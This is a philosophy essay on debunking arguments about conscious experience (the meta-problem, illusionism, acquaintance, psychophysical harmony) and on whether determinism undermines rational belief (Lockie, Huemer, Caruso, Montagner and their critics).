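A neuroscientist could explain why the woman believes there is a table in front of her by describing signals in her visual system, without mentioning a table. The same signals could occur without a table, for instance if someone stimulated her brain, but her belief is well founded because a table did cause them. A physicist could describe the whole scene as a collection of particles, also without mentioning a table, yet some of those particles make up the table. If an explanation that left out tables were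 enough to debunk our belief in them, the same method would debunk nearly everything we believe.

So premise 2 is plausible only if "independent" means that experience neither causes nor makes up any part of the process that leads to the belief. Solving the meta-problem wouldn't establish that experience is independent in this sense. Chalmers suggests that experience may *realise* the process, meaning that experience carries out what the scientific explanation describes in structural terms. Similarly, an account of how a program sorts a list of names doesn't mention silicon, but in most computers silicon does the sorting. Russellian monists can say that experience, or something that gives rise to it, plays the role of matter in the brain. Interactionists can say that experience fills a gap that physics leaves. A physicalist who thinks that pain is pattern B has the easiest answer, because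 any explanation that includes pattern B already includes pain.

An epiphenomenalist can't say any of this, so she has to accept premise 1, at least for the phenomenal judgment behind her words.

### Is it obvious that people feel pain?

She can still appeal to acquaintance, as Chalmers did in reply to the argument from the twin. If experience is given to us directly, our beliefs about it don't need the right causes. Her belief differs from the man's belief in a god in the thunder because she doesn't seem to infer her pain from anything. He inferred the god to explain a noise, so a better explanation of the noise removes his reason for believing in it.

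Chalmers also turns this into an argument against strong illusionism, modelled on the philosopher G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, which Moore gave by holding up his hands. Chalmers argues that people sometimes feel pain, but that nobody does if strong illusionism is true, so strong illusionism is false. Illusionists will reply that their theory predicts he would find the first premise obvious. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds the premise obvious.

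The illusionist thinks there is no such evidence, and at this point the two sides have little more to say to each other. Chalmers admits that the illusionist has the better replies. François Kammerer, in *How can you be so sure?* (2022), argues that defenders of the Moorean argument can't show that its main premise has the kind of support they need. Joseph Levine, who believes in experience, also has doubts about acquaintance. In *On the Meta-Problem* (2019), he finds it unclear how being acquainted with what an experience presents, such as the colour of a tomato, could supply data about the experience itself.

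Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, imagines someone who is directly acquainted with the redness of a tomato. If a clever but misleading argument persuaded her that colours are illusions, she ought to become less sure that the tomato is red. So acquaintance alone doesn't put a belief beyond doubt, and Chalmers needs to explain why acquaintance with pain is different. Pautz suspects that we may have to accept, without explanation, that we can be certain of our own experiences.

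None of this shows that illusionism is true. In *The Abolition of Phenomena*, Balog (2023) argues that reasoning alone is enough to reject strong illusionism, and that the view undermines its own supporters' moral concerns. Most people think operating on a child without an anaesthetic is wrong chiefly because it would hurt. A strong illusionist has to explain the wrong differently, perhaps by the child's desperate efforts to make it stop. That explanation might work, but having to give up the ordinary one is a serious drawback of avoiding the hard problem this way.

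### Coincidence

Acquaintance is a reply about justification, and Chalmers recognises that it leaves something out. He therefore considers a second argument, which concerns only the phenomenal judgments that the woman shares with her twin:

1. There is an explanation of our phenomenal judgments that is independent of experience.
2. If so, and if those judgments are correct, it is a coincidence that they are correct.
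3. It is not a coincidence that they are correct.
4. So they are not correct.

This argument supports illusionism directly, since its conclusion is that the judgments are false. An epiphenomenalist could reject premise 3 and accept that the judgments are true only by luck. Most people would rather find a reason why the judgments match the experiences.

If experience realises the process that produces people's judgments about consciousness, it is no more a coincidence that those judgments are correct than that people who see tables are right about tables. But Chalmers is uneasy even about this, because the structure of the process seems to explain what people say, whatever realises it. That makes the presence of experience look like "a fortunate and optional extra".

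One way to remove the luck is to claim that only experience could have played its causal role. Hedda Hassel Mørch proposed in 2018 that experiences are by their nature powers to affect things, so that pain, for example, couldn't be pain if it didn't tend to make people avoid its source. On a strong version of this view, only pain could play exactly that role. Pautz doubts that Chalmers can accept this solution, because Chalmers thinks that what is conceivable is possible, and it seems conceivable that something unfelt could play the role instead.

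Pautz also questions whether the mere possibility of judgments without experience creates a problem. Suppose pain is a carbon-based process, and silicon creatures could have a slightly different process that led them to say the same things. By this definition they would feel no pain. But if the difference between carbon and silicon is trivial, we aren't especially lucky to have the carbon version. He thinks the serious coincidence is how well our experiences suit our behaviour.

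### Psychophysical harmony

Epiphenomenalists usually say that experience and judgment match because they have a common cause in the brain, just as low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and rain. Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett argue in *Psychophysical Harmony* that a common cause isn't enough to explain the match.

They describe two machines that print words and make sounds. The first always makes a crunching sound before it prints HIGH and a soft buzz before it prints LOUD. The second makes a high-pitched sound before HIGH and a loud one before LOUD. A mechanism inside each machine could explain why certain sounds go with certain words, but not why the second machine's sounds fit what its words mean.

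People are like the second machine. The woman's brain makes her say that her burn feels bad, and it does feel bad. Cutter and Crummett call this fit between our experiences and our judgments about them semantic harmony. They also describe normative harmony, a term they take from Pautz, which is a fit between what our experiences give us reason to do and what our brains make us do. The woman's pain gives her a reason to pull her hand away, and her brain makes her do so.

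James had already asked why damage hurts rather than feeling delightful, and Yetter-Chappell admitted that under other laws people might have thought that pain feels good. Pautz gives a starker example, in which the laws attach the same sensation to every brain state, a lukewarm feeling all over the body, as if lying in a pool. If causal closure held, people would still gobble up oranges, spit out rotten meat and say that red looks more like orange than like green, even though the lukewarm feeling would be all they ever felt.

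Some of what they said might still be true, because experience helps to fix what words for experiences mean. If everyone's experiences of red and green were swapped, for instance, "reddish experience" would probably refer to the experience they actually had when looking at tomatoes. But in Pautz's example there is only one experience, so nobody could be right in saying that one colour experience resembles a second more than a third.

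As James saw, natural selection can't explain why pulling away goes with pain if experience has no effects. Appealing to a common cause doesn't help either, though it might in ethics. Bhogal's *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?* describes a well-known reply to people who try to debunk moral beliefs. Feeding a child helps it survive, which explains both why evolution made parents believe they should do it and why doing it is good, so it is no accident that the belief is true. But Cutter and Crummett point out that even if something in the brain causes both an experience and a judgment about it, that gives us no reason to expect the experience to suit the judgment.

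### Who has to explain the harmony?

According to Pautz, the problem of normative harmony depends on three assumptions: that experiences are distinct from physical states, that they give us reasons by their nature, and that causal closure holds. Epiphenomenalists accept the first and third, so the problem is most serious for them.

Epiphenomenalists could give up the second by saying that pain is bad only because it goes with efforts to escape. Cutter and Crummett reply with the case of a mind that has no body but feels exactly what a torture victim feels. It can't flinch or cry out, yet its pain seems just as bad. Even if epiphenomenalists could answer this, they would still have to explain why so much of what we say about our experiences is true.

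Interactionists reject causal closure, so they can say that the woman pulls her hand away because it hurts. This answer isn't quite complete, because if the laws had made pain draw animals towards whatever caused it, natural selection would presumably have attached pain to food. The answer is better if interactionists add, with Mørch, that pain by its nature drives people away from its cause.

Identity theorists reject the first assumption. If pain is pattern B, there aren't two things that need to match. But it is hard to see how a pattern of firing could be bad in itself, so they will probably have to say that pain is bad because people try to avoid it. Pautz rejects this because he finds it obvious that some experiences are bad in themselves. He adds that a physicalist who treats experiences as distinct from brain states, but necessarily produced by them, faces the same problem as an epiphenomenalist.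 Calling the laws necessary doesn't explain why they all happen to produce a good fit.

Strong illusionists deny that there are any experiences to match with anything. Pautz thinks they may still face a version of the problem, since the illusion of being in pain might itself give someone a reason to make it stop. He also asks how a brain could represent the felt quality of red if nobody had ever experienced it and nobody could define it.

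Cutter and Crummett think the best explanation of harmony is God, who would have reason to choose laws under which creatures can act sensibly and understand their own feelings. They illustrate the argument with made-up numbers. Suppose someone starts out thinking atheism is ten times as probable as theism, and harmony is 50 times as likely under theism as under atheism. Taking harmony into account should raise her probability for theism from about 9% to about 83%. Cutter and Crummett consider 50 a very conservative figure.

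Pautz objects that the initial probability of such a God might be extremely low, and asks why we shouldn't infer a God who loves cheese from the amount of cheese on earth. Cutter and Crummett answer that a perfectly good and powerful God is a much simpler and less arbitrary hypothesis than a cheese-loving one. But if harmony is very unlikely given epiphenomenalism and no God, an epiphenomenalist can give up epiphenomenalism instead of accepting God. Cutter and Crummett maintain that their argument also works for interactionists and physicalists, but an identity theorist who thinks that pain is bad because people avoid it will deny that the harmony involves any luck.

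## Determinism and rational belief since 2018

According to Chevarie-Cossette, few philosophers after the 1970s took seriously the old charge that determinism undermines all rational belief. Robert Lockie then defended it at book length in *Free will and epistemology* (2018). Haldane and Popper had worried that if physical causes produce our beliefs, reasons play no part in producing them. Lockie instead worries that determinism leaves us with no duties as thinkers, and that without such duties we can't be justified in believing anything.

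### The lazy detective

Lockie describes a lazy, conceited detective who flatters his way into leading a murder investigation. He fails to seal the crime scene in time, contaminates the DNA evidence and barely studies the witness statements, but becomes sincerely convinced that a certain suspect did it. Lockie accepts that people can't choose their beliefs at will, so the detective may have been unable to resist this conclusion by then. But his belief is still unjustified, because he neglected his duties in reaching it. These duties concern how people look for evidence and think about it, and Lockie derives them all from one basic duty to aim at truth and avoid error.

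As Lockie explains in *How could we rationally suppose that we lack free will?*, the book also uses research on the slow, deliberate kind of thinking that people can control. A determinist can accept that people have this control, and add that earlier causes settle how they use it. Lockie therefore needs a further argument, which Zanetti sets out in steps much like these:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can reason in any way other than the way she does.
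2. A person fails in her duties as a thinker only if she could have reasoned otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody ever fails in these duties, and no belief is unjustified in that sense.
4. If no belief is unjustified in that sense, no belief is justified in that sense either.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified, in that sense, in believing anything, including determinism.

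Step 2 relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If the argument works, determinism is self-undermining.

Compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if determinism is true, usually reject step 1. They may say that the detective could have sealed the scene earlier because he would have done so if he had chosen to. A determinist who denies free will can't easily say this, but she can accept the conclusion and point out that it concerns only one sense of "justified". Her belief may still rest on good evidence or come from a reliable way of forming beliefs.

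Lockie agrees that this other kind of justification exists, but denies that it could be the only kind. He argues that someone who wants us to stop talking about the duties of thinkers is telling us that we ought to stop. He calls this duty "the ought that urges us to eliminate itself".

### Being able not to

Several critics responded in *Free Will and Epistemology*, a 2019 special issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy that followed two conferences on the book. Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu argue that Lockie's conclusion doesn't follow even if "ought" implies "can" and determinism leaves people unable to do otherwise.

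Suppose determinism is true and a woman believes that 1 + 1 = 2. She couldn't have believed anything else, so she had no duty to believe anything else, but this doesn't threaten her belief. To show that she had no duty to believe that 1 + 1 = 2, Lockie needs another principle, that a person ought to do something only if she is able *not* to do it. Elzein and Pernu find this principle implausible. Most of us can't doubt that 1 + 1 = 2, and it would be strange if that took away our justification for believing it. Similarly, someone who is unable to hold her hand in a flame for five minutes still ought not to do it. "Ought" seems to imply "can" because demanding the impossible is unreasonable, but this is no reason against demanding what a person will do anyway.

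Elzein and Pernu argue against the view that people have duties only where they are responsible for what they do. Their example is a five-year-old whose parents tell her not to touch a live wire. She may be too young to deserve praise or blame, but she still ought not to touch it, because it will give her a shock. Elzein separately argues against the "able not to" principle as applied to moral duty.

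Lockie defends step 4 by saying that the word "justified" needs a contrast. Someone who can't make sense of a thing not being red, he says, can't use the word "red", and the same goes for "justified". Elzein and Pernu answer that a determinist does understand the contrast, since she can imagine a world where determinism is false and people neglect their duties.

This protects the woman's reasons for her belief, but it leaves the idea of duty little use in judging beliefs. If "ought" implies "can" and nobody can do otherwise, even the lazy detective has broken no duty. The determinist then can't recommend her own belief by saying that she broke no duty in reaching it. She has to appeal to the quality of her evidence, which Elzein and Pernu already consider the source of the pressure to believe something.

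### A simpler Epicurean argument

Chevarie-Cossette offers an argument that avoids the "able not to" principle. It is aimed at people who deny free will on the grounds that nobody can ever do otherwise:

1. If nobody can ever do or believe otherwise, there are no obligations.
2. If there are no obligations, nobody believes anything irrationally.
3. If nobody believes anything irrationally, nobody believes anything rationally.
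4. So if nobody can ever do or believe otherwise, nobody rationally believes that there is no free will.

On this argument, a particular person may be rational in believing something she can't doubt, but there can be rational beliefs only if there are also irrational ones. In support of step 1, Chevarie-Cossette argues that if "ought" implies "can", people who can't do otherwise could be obliged to do only what they already do, which would make sense only for saints. In support of step 3, he says that we regard toddlers as neither rational nor irrational because the standards of rationality don't apply to them.

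He thinks that people who deny free will can avoid the problem only by admitting that people can sometimes do otherwise or by giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can". He suggests giving up the principle, though many of them rely on it in their own arguments.

Chevarie-Cossette considers a less demanding solution, which is to treat the rules of rational belief like those of etiquette. A guest who rushes from the table because of a food allergy has broken a rule of etiquette, even though she couldn't help it. On this view, a man in a tinfoil hat who can't stop believing contradictions is likewise irrational. Chevarie-Cossette is reluctant to accept the comparison because having true beliefs seems to matter in itself, unlike etiquette. But a standard can matter a great deal even when it applies to something that can't meet it. A heart that can't pump properly is a bad heart, which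 matters to its owner, and the man in the tinfoil hat may be a bad reasoner in much the same way.

Chevarie-Cossette also rejects an argument that our beliefs are not really our own because their causes lie outside us. Perhaps a child soldier isn't responsible for his violence because he isn't responsible for what made him violent, but using evidence doesn't require responsibility for its causes. A detective who infers from an earring that the killer was a woman must know about the earring himself, but he doesn't have to be responsible for whatever led him to notice it.

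### Judging without duties

Zanetti disputes Lockie's claim that anyone who argues for determinism is already committed to duties. He asks whether a person could rationally make a judgment while denying what it supposedly commits her to. A detective can't rationally say that the suspect did it but that there is no evidence. Nor can he comfortably add that he investigated carelessly, since he might then have missed something. But he could say that the suspect did it, that the evidence is good, that he investigated carefully, and that nobody has a *duty* to be careful. The last claim may be false, but it doesn't undermine the others.

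The same goes for the basic duty to aim at truth. A determinist can aim at the truth without thinking she has an obligation to, just as an archer can aim at the centre of a target. When she argues with an opponent, she presents her view as correct and well supported, which gives him a reason to accept it without assigning him a duty. Zanetti adds that Lockie should welcome this point, since he himself denies that we have duties to believe particular things, on the grounds that we can't control our beliefs directly. If arguing for a view implied that others had a duty to believe it, Lockie would contradict himself by arguing for his own.

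Lockie had seen only the abstracts when he wrote the preface to the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy issue, so he answered in general terms. He concedes that his argument seems easy to resist by adopting a notion of justification that doesn't involve duties, but he doubts that such a notion could fully replace the old one. He compares his critics to Paul Churchland, a philosopher who wanted to replace our ordinary talk of beliefs and reasons with a new scientific framework. Churchland said that "we need only construct it, and move in", and Lockie asks whether anyone could live there. He also points out that Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1967 that knowledge depends on how a belief was caused, exempted the question of whether his own analysis was correct.

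Zanetti's determinist doesn't need a new framework to replace duties, because people already speak of evidence, care and correctness. Lockie hasn't shown that each of these implicitly involves a duty. *Robert Lockie's Transcendental Arguments against Determinism* (2024) also concludes that Lockie's arguments are ineffective, and finds problems in his idea of freedom as self-determination.

Zanetti says that even if Lockie were right, he would have shown only that we have to presuppose freedom when we make judgments, which we might have to do even if all the evidence pointed the other way. Lockie counts Immanuel Kant among his predecessors, but according to Pereboom's *Kant on Free Will* (2025), Kant held that we can't establish that we are free, or even that freedom is possible. In Kant's view, we can show only that the idea of freedom is consistent, and our justification for believing in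 it is practical, since we need to think of ourselves as having moral obligations.

Others argue that people actually have libertarian free will, a kind of free will that determinism would rule out. In *A rationalist argument for libertarian free will*, Panagiotou (2020) assumes that "ought" implies "can" and argues that reasons, including reasons for belief, apply only to beings who are able to do otherwise. *An Explanation and Defense of the Free-Thinking Argument* argues that people are sometimes responsible for their thinking, and that they never would be without libertarian freedom. A determinist can agree that people are sometimes responsible if this means only that they respond to evidence. If it means that they deserve blame for reasoning badly, the argument gives her no reason to think that rational belief depends on it.

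### Huemer's proof

The philosopher Michael Huemer has an argument with a bolder conclusion, that determinism is false. He thought of it as a student, and journals turned it down about fifteen times before he published a short version in 2009, in a chapter on the film *Minority Report*. It runs:

1. We should believe only what is true.
2. If someone should do something, she can do it.
3. If determinism is true, people do everything that they can do.
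4. So if determinism is true, people do everything that they should do.
5. So if determinism is true, we believe only what is true.
6. Huemer believes that he has free will.
7. So if determinism is true, Huemer has free will.
8. So determinism is false.

The last step follows because Huemer defines determinism so that it excludes free will. Compatibilists reject step 3. They say that a woman who drank coffee this morning could have drunk tea, because she would have done so if she had wanted to. So even if determinism is true, there was something she could have done but didn't. Huemer acknowledges that he is arguing against hard determinism, on which there is only ever one thing a person can do, and not against compatibilism. Step 3 is true by definition under hard determinism, but the proof doesn't apply to the compatibilist's version of determinism.

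The proof doesn't need steps 6 and 7, which make it seem aimed at people who discuss free will. According to step 5, nobody in a deterministic world has ever had a false belief. Some people have believed that the earth is flat, so step 5 is enough to refute determinism. The proof depends on whether steps 1 and 2 are true in the same sense of "should".

If "should" expresses a duty, step 2 is plausible but step 1 is not. An ancient astronomer with misleading evidence may have been unable to avoid a false belief about the sun, in which case he had no duty to avoid it. Step 1 is fine if "should" expresses a standard of correctness, but step 2 then fails, because a faulty calculator should display 391 for 17 × 23 even though it can't.

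Huemer denies that there is any sense of "should" in which we should do the impossible. He would also accept replacing "true" in step 1 with "best justified by our evidence". The conclusion then becomes that if determinism is true, the evidence favours free will, which a hard determinist would probably not want to accept. The change deals with the astronomer case but not the calculator case, since a belief can fall short of the evidence even if the believer couldn't have done better.

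He has a good reply to people who reject step 1 merely because it conflicts with determinism. The premises of any valid argument conflict with the denial of its conclusion, so that conflict alone can't make an argument bad. He defends step 1 by saying that all reasoning presupposes it. But Zanetti's archer gives the hard determinist an independent reason to doubt this defense. Reasoning may presuppose that we should aim for true beliefs, without presupposing a duty that implies the power to do otherwise.

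### Choosing when only one choice is possible

Reasoning also involves decisions, such as whether to check a proof again or which witness to interview first. Some philosophers think a determinist can't make such decisions rationally. They say she must believe that each option is open to her in order to deliberate, and this contradicts her belief that only one is possible.

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, begins his reply with an argument in the style of Moore. That morning he thought about the weather and whom he might meet, and decided what to wear. He believed throughout that earlier causes determined his actions. He is more certain of these facts than of any philosophical argument that they are incompatible. His opponents can answer that he did deliberate, but not rationally, because his beliefs were inconsistent. He therefore adopts two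 conditions from Derk Pereboom to show that his beliefs were consistent.

The first requirement is that the options be open as far as the person knows. Caruso wasn't certain which shirt he would pick, and he knew of no settled fact that ruled any of them out. This isn't enough, as Peter van Inwagen showed with the example of a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one of them is locked but doesn't know which. He seems unable to deliberate about which door to leave by, only about which handle to try. A determinist appears to be in the same position, since she thinks that all but one of her options are ruled out.

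The second condition explains the difference. The person must believe that, for each option, if she judged it best, she would normally do it as a result. The man in the room doesn't believe this, because if he decides on the locked door he won't get out. Caruso did believe it about his shirts. Earlier causes may have settled which shirt he would judge best, but they did so partly through his thinking about it.

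This seems right, and it shows why determinism doesn't make careful thought pointless. Yishai Cohen has objected that, by these standards, someone could rationally deliberate even if she believed that manipulators determined whatever she decided. Caruso accepts this, arguing that a person may be the source of her decision in the sense deliberation requires without being its source in the sense free will requires.

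### An argument from risk

The physicist Nicolas Gisin raised a different worry in 2014, about the choices involved in inquiry. Without free will, he wrote, we might live in a world where objects tend to fly upwards, but be programmed to look only when they are falling. Montagner (2025) turns this worry into a formal argument in *Epistemic Risk and the Transcendental Case Against Determinism*. The argument's main idea is that a belief isn't knowledge if it ran too great a risk of being false.

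Montagner measures this risk by considering possible worlds where the same person forms the same belief in the same way. Suppose a woman reads the time from a clock so fragile that it is broken in 99% of these worlds. If she has good reason to think that it is working, she may still know the time, because the worlds where it is broken are remote from ours. The belief is risky only if it is false in enough of the *close* worlds. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

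1. If determinism is true, everything depends only on which initial state the universe had.
2. The initial state was either necessary or completely random.
3. If everything depends only on a single fact of this kind, all possible worlds count as very close to ours.
4. So if determinism is true, the worlds where the clock is broken are very close, and the woman doesn't know the time.
5. But people do know some things of this sort, so determinism is false.

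Montagner used Lean, a computer program that checks proofs, to confirm that the conclusion follows from the axioms. A determinist therefore has to reject an axiom, and step 3 is the weakest point. Montagner treats the initial state like the result of a die roll, which can be different but not slightly or very different. On this view, a world that began with one speck of matter slightly out of place is as close to ours as a world that never had any stars. Montagner defends this by arguing that quantum physics describes the initial state as a whole that can't be split into independent parts.

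Even if that is so, the clock is no more likely to mislead. A clockmaker judges the risk by examining the springs and asking what a knock or a little dust would do to them, and her answer is the same whether or not determinism is true. The other half of step 2 makes the result even stranger, because if the initial state was necessary, the clock couldn't have been broken, yet by this argument its being broken is a serious risk.

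### Reliable and responsive thinkers

The determinist's replies to Lockie and Huemer both work only if a thinker can form beliefs well without the power to do otherwise. The two main candidates for what makes this possible are reliability and responsiveness to reasons. A way of forming beliefs is reliable if it mostly produces true ones. A thinker is responsive to reasons if her beliefs would change in the right way if the reasons changed.

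A way of forming beliefs can be reliable without being responsive to whether those beliefs are true. A drug that made people believe every sum in an arithmetic book would be perfectly reliable if the book had no mistakes, but someone who took it would have believed a misprint just as firmly. A person who worked through the sums would have noticed the misprint. Responsiveness is the more demanding standard, and it is closer to what we want from a thinker.

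A deterministic reasoner can still respond to evidence. Suppose two detectives both accuse the butler, and earlier causes fixed everything that each of them did. If the DNA had matched the gardener, the first detective would have accused the gardener, but the second would still have accused the butler. Only the first responds to the evidence, even though the actions of both are determined. It may be unfair to blame the second detective, but it would still be foolish to rely on him.

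Lockie could ask how the first detective knows that he is responsive, since he has to use his own reasoning to check. But a thinker with libertarian freedom has to do the same, and her power to reason otherwise includes the power to reason badly. Panagiotou raises a deeper objection, that thinking in the light of reasons is more than being caused to think by one's own mental states. If so, the first detective doesn't have reasons, however well he follows the evidence. But this objection, like Eccles's earlier version, needs an independent argument that causes and reasons exclude each other.

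### Why this doesn't settle trust in experience

Suppose the woman with the coffee lives in a deterministic world and responds well to reasons, both in arithmetic and in judging whether the cup is hot. She also believes she is tasting something bitter.

If epiphenomenalism is true, then she, like the person who took the drug, would have held this last belief even if it had been false. The belief may still seem responsive, because adding sugar changes both the taste and what she says about it, but the sugar changes her brain, which causes both changes.

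An epiphenomenalist might answer that we trust arithmetic even though numbers don't affect the brain either. But the steps a careful person follows to do a sum could never have led her to a false answer, while the steps behind the woman's judgment could have occurred without any taste. So the woman, unlike the mathematician, needs acquaintance or something like it.

Libertarian freedom wouldn't help the epiphenomenalist here. The woman might freely attend to the coffee as carefully as Lockie could ask, but if causal closure holds, her zombie twin would take another sip, frown in concentration and give the same report.
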